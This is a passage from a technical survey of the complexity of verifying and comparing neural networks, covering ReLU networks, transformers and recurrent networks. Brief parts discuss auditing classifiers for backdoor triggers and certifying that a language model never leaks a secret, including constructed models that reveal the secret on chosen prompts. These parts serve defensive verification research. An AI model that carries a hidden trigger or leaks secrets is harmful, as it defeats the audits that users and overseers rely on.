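| 3 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅓ |

A corner that violates k clauses therefore has the output (m − k)/3.

To find the output between the corners, let δ be the distance from a coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For an entry with value v, the distance |v − ½| equals ½ − δ. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the entry's unit contributes

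⅔ · ReLU(v − ½) = (v − ½ + ½ − δ)/3 = (v − δ)/3.

The three entry units together contribute A − D/3, where D is the sum of the three distances. Subtracting ReLU(A − ⅓) replaces A with the smaller of A and ⅓, so the whole clause contributes

min(A, ⅓) − D/3.

This expression is never above ⅓. Round every coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ rounded up. If the resulting corner violates the clause, all three values have been rounded down to 0, so each value v equals its distance δ. Then A = D/3, and the clause contributes at most 0. The output at x is therefore no higher than at the corner x rounds to, so the maximum on the box is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

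The output g(x) is also never below −m/6, which it equals at the centre of the box. A value v is never smaller than its distance δ, so A is at least D/3. A clause therefore contributes at least 0 if D ≤ 1 and at least (1 − D)/3 otherwise. Every coordinate is within ½ of 0 or 1, so D is at most 3/2 and each clause contributes at least −1/6.

We now compare g with a network that always outputs 0, using the tolerance ε = m/3. If some assignment satisfies the formula, g reaches m/3 at that corner, so the difference there is not below ε. If none does, u is at least 1 and all outputs of g lie between −m/6 and (m − 1)/3, so the difference is below ε everywhere. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

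For example, three variables allow eight different clauses that mention each variable once, and every assignment violates exactly one of them. The network for this formula outputs 7/3 at every corner. The clause (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) is false only when all three variables are false. Replacing it with a second copy of another clause makes the formula satisfiable and raises the output at (0, 0, 0) to 8/3. With ε = 8/3, the first network is ε-equivalent to zero and the second is not.

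Exact equality is trivial to decide for the same networks, because they all output −m/6 at the centre of the box, and a single evaluation there proves that none of them is identically zero. For other pairs with one hidden layer, the algorithm of the previous section only has to check that creases cancel, one hyperplane at a time. With a tolerance, creases may remain, so an algorithm has to determine how high the units together can raise the output.

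Approximate checking is also NP-hard. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. In the second case, g never exceeds 0.3m. The checker's task is therefore NP-hard even if it may give either answer when the largest difference falls between 0.3m and m/3.

Deciding top-1 equivalence is also coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Let a classifier give class 1 the constant score m/3 − 1/6 and class 2 the score g(x). Class 2 has the higher score somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, the classifier is top-1 equivalent to one that always chooses class 1.

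### Few inputs

Restricting the number of inputs makes the problem easier if the number of layers is also limited. The hyperplanes of 1,000 hidden units cut a two-dimensional input space into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. The network is affine on each region, so linear programs can find its largest and smallest outputs there. A second hidden layer of 1,000 units cuts each region into at most 500,501 smaller ones, for a total of at most about 2.5 · 10¹¹.

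In general, a network with n inputs and d hidden layers of m units has on the order of mⁿᵈ regions. If n and d are fixed, this number grows polynomially with m, and enumerating the regions decides all three kinds of equivalence in polynomial time. The method is useless for an image with 784 pixels because the exponent is too large.

A better algorithm would keep the number of inputs out of the exponent, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. It proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. Such an algorithm would therefore yield similarly fast algorithms for a large class of problems, including finding k people in a group who all know each other, and most complexity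 theorists doubt that those algorithms exist. The result also applies to exact equivalence with two hidden layers, because adding a ReLU after the output turns the question about positive outputs into an equivalence question, as in the previous section.

The same paper concluded that enumeration is close to optimal because the exponent must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. That conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm (see the first section) refutes. The W[1]-hardness result still holds because it was proved by a reduction.

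### Narrow networks

The problem is hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one input between 0 and 1, few units per layer and any number of layers. With one unit per layer, the function is monotone and has polynomially many pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. With four units per layer, verification is NP-complete, and deciding whether the output is 0 for every input is coNP-complete. Comparing such a network with the zero network is therefore as hard as the general problem. The cases of two and three units per layer are open.

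A formula normally needs one input for each variable. Bournez and colleagues instead store a whole assignment in one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To extract the first digit, the network uses a function that equals 1 up to ½, rises to 3 between ½ and ¾, and stays at 3 after that. No valid number lies where the function rises. Ordinary binary digits would require a jump at ½, which a ReLU network cannot produce because it computes a continuous function.

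In each round, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the first digit, which moves the other digits forward. It then adds the removed digit at the end, so 7/16 becomes 13/16, then returns to 7/16 after another round. After n rounds, the network has processed every variable and restored the original number.

A second number serves as a flag. The network sets it to ¾ at the start of each clause and subtracts ¾ once a digit satisfies the clause. For the formula (x₁ OR NOT x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂), the input 7/16 violates the second clause and gives the output ¾. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", gives 0. Each layer has three units, two for the stored numbers and one for intermediate results.

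Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, but the network has to handle them too. Bournez and colleagues add a small network that applies the same function n times and returns 0 only near the 2ⁿ valid numbers. The fourth unit carries this result through the remaining layers. The number of layers grows with the product of the numbers of variables and clauses, so enumerating regions does not solve these instances in polynomial time.

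### Limited precision

Computers store inputs and weights with finitely many bits. A network with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible input combinations, and a program can test them all. But the problem becomes hard again as the number of inputs grows. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that verification with linear conditions remains NP-complete for quantised networks, which use numbers from a fixed finite format. The problem is in NP because an input has a limited number of bits and can itself serve as the certificate. The hardness proof reuses Sälzer and Lange's SAT reduction, whose constants 0, ½ and 1 are exact in any reasonable format.

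Similar arguments work for exact equivalence. A counterexample is short and can be checked by running both networks on it. The hardness argument uses Wurm's network from the previous section, whose output at a corner is the number of satisfied clauses and never exceeds the highest corner value anywhere else. Subtracting m − 1 and applying a ReLU gives a network that outputs 1 at satisfying corners and is zero everywhere if no corner is satisfying. A fixed-point format with a few bits after the point, and enough before it to count the clauses, can evaluate this network without rounding.

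According to Alsmann and colleagues, two features other than quantisation explain the increased complexity in an earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues, which some researchers had taken to mean that quantisation makes verification harder than NP. The conditions in that result can refer to individual bits, and the number of bits is part of the input. A short instruction such as "use a billion bits" can then require inputs far longer than the description of the network. For fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant length, this version is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes both NP and coNP. If the network is already in its final format, the problem is NP-complete even with conditions on individual bits.

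Rounding also affects what "equivalent" means. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 10¹⁶, so adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gives 0, while adding 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 gives 1. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units are exactly equivalent over the real numbers but may produce different outputs on a computer. An auditor who compares a model with a reordered copy may therefore need to allow small differences between their outputs.

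### Other activation functions

In 2024 Wurm classified equivalence and related problems by the networks' activation function. If the activation function is the identity, each network is affine and equivalence is in P, because comparing the two networks at n + 1 suitable points is enough, as in the algorithm for one hidden layer. If the activation function is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, equivalence is in coNP, because a certificate of difference can record which piece each unit uses, as it does for ReLU.

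As with ReLU, equivalence is coNP-complete for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor a instead of replacing them with 0. Two leaky units can reproduce a ReLU, since

ReLU(z) = (L(z) + a·L(−z)) / (1 − a²),

where L is the leaky ReLU.

Verifying networks whose activation functions are nonlinear polynomials or the usual S-shaped functions is at least as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most theorists expect it to be harder. Wurm notes in his 2026 paper that such hardness carries over to deciding equality if the networks can be constant exactly when the original problem has no solution. ReLU networks can meet this condition because they can be flat almost everywhere and still have a small peak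 somewhere.

A polynomial cannot be flat everywhere except for one peak, because a polynomial that is not identically zero is zero only on a set without volume. If two networks with polynomial activations compute different functions, they will therefore almost certainly give different outputs on a random input. The exact outputs may be too long to write down, but a program can compute them modulo a random prime instead. Exact equivalence therefore has a fast randomised algorithm for these networks, even though verifying them is harder than verifying ReLU networks. Networks with S-shaped activations such as tanh also differ almost everywhere if they differ at all, but the difference may be too small to detect without extremely precise arithmetic.

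### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks in these proofs have carefully coordinated weights, which training is unlikely to produce. Smoothed analysis is a way to test whether the difficulty disappears when the weights are slightly off. An adversary chooses the network, random noise shifts every weight, and the running time is averaged over the noise. This method explained why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice although it is slow on specially constructed examples.

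Soltanalian proved that noise does not have this effect on verification. The starting networks have one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). If a sound and complete verifier could check an upper limit on the output in expected polynomial time, whatever the starting network, then every problem in NP would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a small chance of error. This would mean that NP is contained in BPP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

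The proof uses the network g and Håstad's theorem. The maximum of g is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The verifier must check the limit halfway between these values, leaving a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. Soltanalian bounds how far each shifted weight can move the output. These bounds add up to about 0.009m on average, roughly half the margin. Because the shifts are independent, their total is rarely far from its average, and the noise changes the verifier's answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Someone could therefore solve SAT by building g, adding the noise and running the verifier.

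The argument also covers ε-equivalence between the noisy network and the zero network, with ε set to the same halfway value. Before noise is added, the output of g is never below −m/6, so noise within the margin cannot lower it to −ε. Deciding exact equivalence, however, becomes trivial, because independent noise on the output biases alone almost certainly makes two networks differ.

This works only if the margin grows with the network. In numerical experiments, Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of the eight-clause network. When every copy contributed to the margin, the proof's bound guaranteed an unchanged answer half the time at a noise level of about 0.0011, however many copies there were. When only one copy contributed, that noise level fell to about 0.0000085 with 128 copies. A construction that depends on one low peak, like network F in the previous section, has no comparable protection.

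The theorem shows that hard instances can exist without exact coincidences among the weights. It does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because an adversary can still choose the starting network. The section "When equal functions force equal weights" discusses what generic weights imply for exact equivalence.

### Smallest networks and unknown weights

An engineer who removes units from a network may want to know whether it still computes the same function. Wurm showed that deciding this is as hard as deciding equivalence in general. Given two networks, we can build a third that computes their difference in a single final unit. Removing that unit leaves a network that always outputs 0, so the removal preserves the third network's function if and only if the first two networks are equivalent.

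Checking whether each unit can be removed on its own is not enough to find a smallest network. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), removing either unit changes the function, but removing both does not. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), removing either or both units changes the function, but the function equals x, which a network without hidden units can compute.

Deciding whether a network is the smallest one for its function means asking whether every smaller network differs from it on some input. The combination of "every" and "some" puts the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP and coNP. This is only an upper limit on the difficulty. Wurm (2024) left open whether the problem is complete for its class, and the 2026 paper still lists no matching lower bound. The upper limit assumes that the smaller network's weights are not too long to write down.

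Wurm did prove completeness at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for a related auditing question, whether a classifier has a backdoor trigger. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that forces the classifier to choose a particular class whenever it appears in a certain part of the input, whatever the rest contains. The result holds when the values in the pattern come from a finite list. A polynomial number of calls to a program for verification or equivalence checking therefore cannot settle the question, unless the hierarchy collapses to a lower level.

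All these problems treat the network's weights as known. In analogue hardware, each stored weight can deviate slightly from its intended value. An auditor might ask whether some choice of weights within the tolerances and some allowed input together produce a forbidden output. Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even if every unit passes its sum on unchanged. Verification of such networks is in P when the weights are known.

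The reason is that unknown weights multiply unknown values. If the input is fixed at 1, a connection from it with unknown weight a delivers the value a, and another with unknown weight b delivers b. A third unknown weight q is used on two connections, one from the input, which delivers q, and one from the unit that holds a, which delivers qa. If the output conditions require q = b and qa = 1, then ab = 1. Linear conditions can also require a + b = c. Deciding whether a system of such equations has a solution is already complete for the existential theory of the reals.

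Tightening the tolerances does not help, because the proof still works if they shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections, as in convolutional networks, and the case without shared weights is open. Today's complete verification programs, discussed in a later section, rely on the weights being constants. Simply adding the weights as unknowns would take the problem outside the linear arithmetic these programs use.

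| Change to the problem | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ε | coNP-complete, and coNP-hard with one hidden layer | *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*; one layer from the network by Soltanalian |
| Same class only (top-1) | coNP-complete | *Revisiting Differential Verification* |
| Fixed number of inputs and layers | Polynomial, but the number of inputs probably has to appear in the exponent | *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* |
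| One input, four units per layer, any depth | Comparison with the zero network is coNP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Quantised network, linear conditions | Verification is NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Units that pass their sums on unchanged | Equivalence is in P | Wurm |
| Gaussian noise of 2⁻¹¹ on every weight | No verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless NP is contained in BPP | Soltanalian |
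| Deciding whether a network is the smallest for its function | In the second level of the polynomial hierarchy; completeness is open | Wurm |
| Weights known only within tolerances | Verification is complete for the existential theory of the reals | Wurm |

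## Transformers and recurrent networks

A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, but a language model takes text of varying length. For language models, the difficulty of deciding equivalence depends mainly on whether the text length is limited and on the precision of the network's calculations. With a length limit and finite precision, the problem is coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Without a length limit, deciding equivalence can require exponential memory, and if precision is also unlimited, no algorithm can do it.

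### Attention

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors in a series of layers. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A layer can have several such sets of scores, called heads. With causal attention, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. Between attention layers, a small feedforward network usually processes each vector separately.

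Practical models use softmax attention, which gives a position with score s a weight proportional to eˢ. Theorists also study two simpler rules. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost. Averaging hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions with the highest score.

| Rule | Weights for the scores 2, 1, 2 |
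|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0, 0, 1 |
| Averaging hard | ½, 0, ½ |

Most of the theorems concern networks that accept or reject a string of tokens. A network accepts if a weighted sum of the numbers in its final vector is positive. Two networks are top-1 equivalent if they accept the same strings. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a network rejects every string. Such a network is equivalent to one that always rejects, so deciding equivalence is at least as hard as deciding emptiness. As with ReLU networks, applying a ReLU to the final sum extends this result to exact equivalence.

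### Texts of limited length

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how hard it is to certify that a language model never reveals a secret, whatever the prompt. If prompts have a maximum length and the model always picks its most likely token, the problem is coNP-complete for general models that run in polynomial time. It is in coNP because a prompt that reveals the secret is a short certificate of a leak. To prove hardness, they construct a model that outputs the secret exactly when the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment of a formula.

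The problem remains coNP-complete even for transformers with two causal attention layers, one head per layer, and no feedforward or normalisation layers. Their numbers need only logarithmically many bits. Each transformer outputs one of two tokens, depending on the sign of a weighted sum. The allowed prompts follow a template in which some positions can be either 0 or 1.

The proof starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be divided into two groups so that at least k edges run between them. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups. Each free bit in the prompt assigns one node to a group. The first attention layer computes two summaries for every possible edge, and the second combines them and compares the total with k. The network outputs the forbidden token exactly when at least k edges run between the groups.

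To extend this result to equivalence, we can compare the network with a second one of the same kind. The second network's final sum has weights of 0 and a constant chosen so that it always outputs the token that isn't forbidden. The two networks are top-1 equivalent on the template's prompts exactly when the first never outputs the forbidden token, so deciding equivalence is coNP-hard. The problem is also in coNP, because any counterexample is a short prompt.

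One attention layer with one head is easier to check. Suppose that the token at position i has the unnormalised weight bᵢ and the value vᵢ, and that the network outputs the forbidden token if

β + (Σ bᵢvᵢ) / (Σ bᵢ) > 0.

Multiplying by the positive denominator gives Σ bᵢ(vᵢ + β) > 0. Each token now contributes separately, so the worst prompt has the token with the largest contribution at each free position. Feng and Stiller extend this to models whose earlier layers combine only a few neighbouring tokens. The method fails with two layers that span the whole prompt, because a token's contribution then depends on tokens elsewhere. Two heads in a single layer are also enough for coNP-completeness, but the hard cases may then depend on exponentially small differences between the scores of the two output tokens, which the two-layer construction avoids.

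Feng and Stiller also construct one transformer with fixed weights that generates text token by token, for which certification is coNP-complete when only the set of allowed prompts varies. Each prompt starts with a formula and ends with a freely chosen assignment. The transformer works through the formula in its generated text and outputs a special token if the assignment satisfies it. Comparing this transformer with a model that never outputs the token is therefore also hard, even though both models are fixed and only the set of prompts changes.

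Many language models choose each token at random, using probabilities the network computes. For these models, certifying that the probability of a leak never exceeds a fixed limit between 0 and 1 is complete for coNPᴾᴾ, a class that probably contains much harder problems than coNP. Even for a single prompt, a checker may have to add up the probabilities of exponentially many texts.

It is easier to show that two such models are not exactly equal if users can see all the generated text. The models give the same distribution over texts exactly when their next-token probabilities agree after every prompt and every partial answer they can produce. A single prompt and partial answer where the probabilities differ is therefore a certificate that the models differ, so the problem stays in coNP. This argument fails if a model hides part of its text, such as the reasoning before an answer, because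 the probability of the visible answer is then a sum over all possible hidden texts.

### Texts of any length

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that equivalence is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention if strings can have any length. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. In their model, weights are fractions, and ReLU layers alternate freely with attention layers. Information about token order comes only from attention heads restricted to earlier or later positions.

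The hardness proof uses small transformers that accept only extremely long strings. In a small example, the transformer accepts strings that list all four-bit numbers in order, each followed by a letter and the separator #:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

The transformer compares each number with the one before, so it doesn't need to count. At each #, an attention head puts all its weight on the nearest # to the left, where earlier layers have already collected the preceding four bits. The new number is one higher than the old one if a single bit changes from 0 to 1, every bit to its right changes from 1 to 0, and every bit to its left stays the same, as in the step from 0101 to 0110. The shortest accepted string has 16 · 6 = 96 tokens. With 20-bit numbers, the transformer only needs to be somewhat larger, but the shortest accepted string has about 23 million tokens.

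The full proof repeats the list many times. Each repetition is one row of a table with 2ᴺ columns, and the N-bit number before each entry gives its column. An attention head scores earlier positions by how many bits of their column number match the current one and breaks ties in favour of the nearest, so it finds the entry in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore check every entry against its neighbour in the same row and the entry in the same column of the previous row.

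If each row records the memory after one step, these local checks can verify a computation that uses 2ᴺ memory cells. The transformer accepts some string exactly when the computation ends successfully, so deciding emptiness is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE. A computation with 2ᴺ bits of memory can also count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and some transformers of polynomial size have a shortest accepted string with at least that many rows. For N = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ rows.

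Exponential memory is also sufficient. A head with unique hard attention copies one vector instead of averaging several, so the numbers in the network stay short even on very long strings. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate a transformer into an exponentially long formula of linear temporal logic, which describes strings using operators such as "since" and "until". A known algorithm decides whether any string satisfies such a formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Two transformers are equivalent if no string satisfies the formula that holds when exactly one of them accepts, so the same algorithm decides equivalence.

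Unlike the coNP results, this theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time algorithm can use only polynomial memory, and by the space hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPSPACE need more. For the same reason, neither difference nor sameness always has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Two different ReLU networks always have a counterexample of polynomial length, but the shortest counterexample for two of these transformers can have a length doubly exponential in their size.

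The difficulty of deciding whether a transformer accepts any string depends on how its attention heads break ties. The counter needs heads that choose the nearest of several tied earlier positions. If every head looks back and chooses the farthest one instead, the problem falls to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of exponential length. NEXP is contained in EXPSPACE and is probably smaller.

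### Unlimited precision

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer on every instance. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer, and unlimited precision. Equivalence is therefore undecidable too. These transformers have no causal mask and no information about token order, so their answer depends only on how often each token occurs.

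The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no algorithm can do this. A transformer can represent such an equation by using the number of times each token occurs as the value of a variable.

Suppose a string has three a's and two b's followed by an end marker, for a total of six tokens. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the weight 1/6, so the first layer can compute the fraction of a's, u = 3/6, at every position. A ReLU then keeps u at the b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, using ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where v is 1 for a b and 0 for any other token. The second layer averages the results and obtains (2 · 3/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of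 the length.

The same method gives x², y² and the constant 1, all divided by the square of the length, where x and y are the numbers of a's and b's. The constant comes from the end marker, which occurs once. A transformer can therefore accept exactly the strings whose counts satisfy x² − 2y² = 1. The string above is one of them, because 9 − 8 = 1. Extra variables such as z = xy reduce equations of higher degree to systems of quadratic equations, so two layers are always enough, though one is not.

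A program that tries every string will eventually find a counterexample if there is one. But no program can compute, in general, an upper limit on the length of the shortest counterexample. If one could, testing all strings up to that length would decide equivalence.

The fractions in this proof need more bits as the string gets longer, but the number of bits only has to grow logarithmically with the string's length. The construction fails with a fixed number of bits. For example, the 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 values from 1/512 up to, but not including, 1/256, so it has to round some of the 255 fractions 1/257, 1/258, …, 1/511 to the same number.

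Undecidability can also arise when a transformer can write unlimited intermediate tokens. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), such a transformer can simulate any computer program, because the tokens record the history of the computation. Deciding whether it ever gives a particular answer, even to a single prompt, is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which is undecidable.

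### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores a fixed number of hidden values. At each step, a layer of units computes new hidden values from the old ones and the current token. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) treats a string as accepted if the network's output exceeds ½. He proves that emptiness, the problem of deciding whether a network accepts no strings at all, is undecidable for recurrent networks with ReLU units and unlimited precision.

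The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states with probabilities that depend on the token. In one of Bollig's examples, the token α leads to state 1 with probability ⅓ and to state 2 with probability ⅔, and the token β swaps the states. After the string αβ, the automaton is in state 1 with probability ⅔. A recurrent network can store the probability of each state and update it with weighted sums, using ReLUs to select the weights for the current token. No algorithm can decide whether some string gives an automaton a probability above ½ of ending in an accepting state, so none can decide emptiness for these networks.

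The result extends to exact equivalence. We can add a hidden unit that computes ReLU(p − ½), where p is the probability of acceptance before the latest token, and use it as the output. The network is then equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no string has an acceptance probability above ½.

Equivalence becomes decidable when precision is fixed. As Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. For 1,000 values of 16 bits, this is about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ states. An algorithm can guess a counterexample one token at a time while storing only the current states of the two networks, which take 2kD bits. It therefore needs only polynomial memory, so equivalence is in PSPACE.

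### Deployed language models

A deployed language model has softmax attention, a maximum context length and numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the coNP results describe it best. The undecidability theorems do not apply, because a program could in principle run both models on every possible prompt. In practice there are too many prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 allow 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts. A later section discusses what statistical tests can establish from a sample of prompts.

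The equivalence problem is in coNP for any deployed model that runs in polynomial time with reproducible arithmetic. The hardness proofs are less informative about such models because they rely on specially constructed weights, as the proofs for ReLU networks do.

The EXPSPACE theorem is further from practice, because its shortest counterexamples are far longer than any context and because it concerns unique hard attention. Unique-hard transformers can recognise every set of strings that softmax transformers with fixed precision can, but the softmax versions might have to be much larger, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave that comparison open. The smaller counter is still relevant, because the complete list of 15-bit numbers takes 557,056 tokens and fits into a context of a million. A small unique-hard transformer could therefore match an always-rejecting one on every shorter prompt and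 still differ from it within the context limit.

Finite precision also makes it harder to say which function a model computes. Feng and Stiller tested 65,536 pairings of an unmodified model with a prompt, first running the prompts in batches of eight and then one at a time. The models always chose the most likely token, yet 22,159 outputs differed between the two runs. Repeating the single-prompt run with the same inputs in the same order reproduced every output. A claim that two deployed models are exactly equivalent therefore has to specify both their weights and how the software runs them.

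### One layer with several heads

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (January 2026), Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues asked whether equivalence of attention models with several heads is decidable. Their model has one softmax attention layer, takes a sequence of arbitrary real vectors as input, and outputs a number. Each head has a matrix W and a vector v. It gives each input vector y the score y·Wx, where x is the last input vector, and outputs the average of the values y·v, weighted by the softmax of the scores.

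With one head, the function determines W and v unless v is zero, and Bhattamishra and colleagues recover both exactly with about d² queries for vectors of length d. With several heads, different weights can give the same function. For example, two heads with the same W and the vectors 0.3b and 0.7b compute the same function as two heads that both have that W and the vector 0.5b. Generic weights exclude such coincidences. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that if two layers with generic weights compute the same function, their heads match up to the parameter symmetries in the next section.

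For the one-layer model in the question, equivalence is decidable even when the weights are not generic. To show this, we subtract the second model from the first, which negates the vector v of each head in the second model. Heads with the same W always produce the same attention weights, so we can merge them by adding their vectors v. The two models are equivalent exactly when every merged vector is zero.

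One direction is immediate. For the other, suppose that the difference is always zero, and consider the input x + u followed by m copies of x. A head gives the first position a score that is higher than the others by t = u·Wx, so its output is

x·v + (u·v) · eᵗ/(eᵗ + m).

The terms x·v add up to 0, because their sum is the output on the single vector x. So the remaining terms add up to 0 for every positive integer m. A finite sum of such fractions that is 0 at infinitely many values of m is 0 wherever it is defined. But each term with u·v ≠ 0 grows without limit as m approaches −eᵗ, and for almost all u and x the value of −eᵗ differs from head to head. No term can then cancel another, so u·v is 0 for every head. This holds for almost all u only if every merged v is zero.

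If the weights are rational numbers, the test takes polynomial time. It resembles the algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which groups units by their hyperplanes and checks that each group cancels. The argument does not extend to several attention layers, because heads in later layers compare vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

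## When equal functions force equal weights

The hardness proofs rely on specially constructed weights. Other theorems show that, for some kinds of network and almost all weights, two weight settings compute the same function only if simple parameter symmetries, such as reordering units, turn one into the other. Checking equivalence then only requires comparing the two sets of weights, allowing for these symmetries.

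Weights are identifiable if the function determines them up to these standard symmetries. Any other change to identifiable weights changes the output on some input. Comparing weights can therefore prove that two models compute different functions, with no need to find an input on which their outputs differ, but it does not show where they differ or by how much.

### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

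We can write a hidden layer and the layer after it as

h = φ(Wx + b) and y = Vh + c,

where φ is the activation function, W and V are matrices of weights, and b and c are biases. Each row of W holds one unit's incoming weights, and the matching column of V holds its outgoing weights.

| Symmetry | Incoming weights and biases | Outgoing weights | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation P | PW, Pb | VP⁻¹ | Any |
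| Positive rescaling D | DW, Db | VD⁻¹ | ReLU |
| Sign flips S | SW, Sb | VS⁻¹ | tanh |

P reorders the units, D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and S is a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 or −1. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so sign flips can leave the network's function unchanged. A tanh layer with five units usually has 5! · 2⁵ = 3,840 equivalent weight settings, while a ReLU layer has infinitely many.

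If these are the only symmetries, a program can put both networks into a standard form and check whether they are identical. For ReLU, it rescales each unit so that the absolute values of its incoming weights and bias add up to 1. For tanh, it flips signs so that each unit's first nonzero incoming weight is positive. In both cases, it then sorts the layer's units, adjusts the outgoing weights and moves on to the next layer. Sorting works when the weights match exactly, but if they only nearly match, the program needs to search for the best permutation, which the next section covers.

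### Tanh networks

In 1992 Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only by a permutation and sign flips. In 1994 Fefferman generalized this to any number of hidden layers for generic weights, where the function also determines the number of layers and units. He extended the function to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points, and recovered the layers from the arrangement of these points. Zhang and Bölcskei cite a 2021 theorem by Vlačić and Bölcskei that the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) accounts for all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture.

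Sussmann's theorem excludes reducible networks, which have more units than they need. With one hidden layer, this happens in three ways:

- a unit's outgoing weights are all 0
- a unit's incoming weights are all 0, so its output is constant and the next bias can replace it
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a common sign.

For example, a·tanh(x) + (2 − a)·tanh(x) equals 2tanh(x) for every a. At a = 0 the first unit contributes nothing, so its incoming weight can take any value. In 2023 Farrugia-Roberts showed that such changes connect all the equivalent weight settings of a reducible network. If most of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of these settings.

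Reducible networks with one hidden layer are still easy to compare. Farrugia-Roberts gave an algorithm that finds the redundant units and merges or removes them. Sussmann's theorem then applies to the remaining units.

### How ReLU layers hide weights

A ReLU unit that is off outputs 0 whatever its exact weights are, so a ReLU network's outputs can carry less information about its weights than a tanh network's. With one hidden layer and generic weights, permutation and rescaling are still the only symmetries. But a unit in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If h₁ and h₂ are two such outputs, ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) is always 0, and small changes to its weights do not change the network's function.

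Similarly, ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) is always on and equals h₁ + 2h₂ + 1. If its outgoing weight is v, we can raise its bias by 1 and lower the next layer's bias by v without changing the function.

A second layer can also hide the place where a first-layer unit switches, as in

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The unit ReLU(x₁) switches on the line x₁ = 0. On that line, the sum inside the outer ReLU is at most −1, so the crease never reaches the output. We can therefore move it. For every t ≥ −1,

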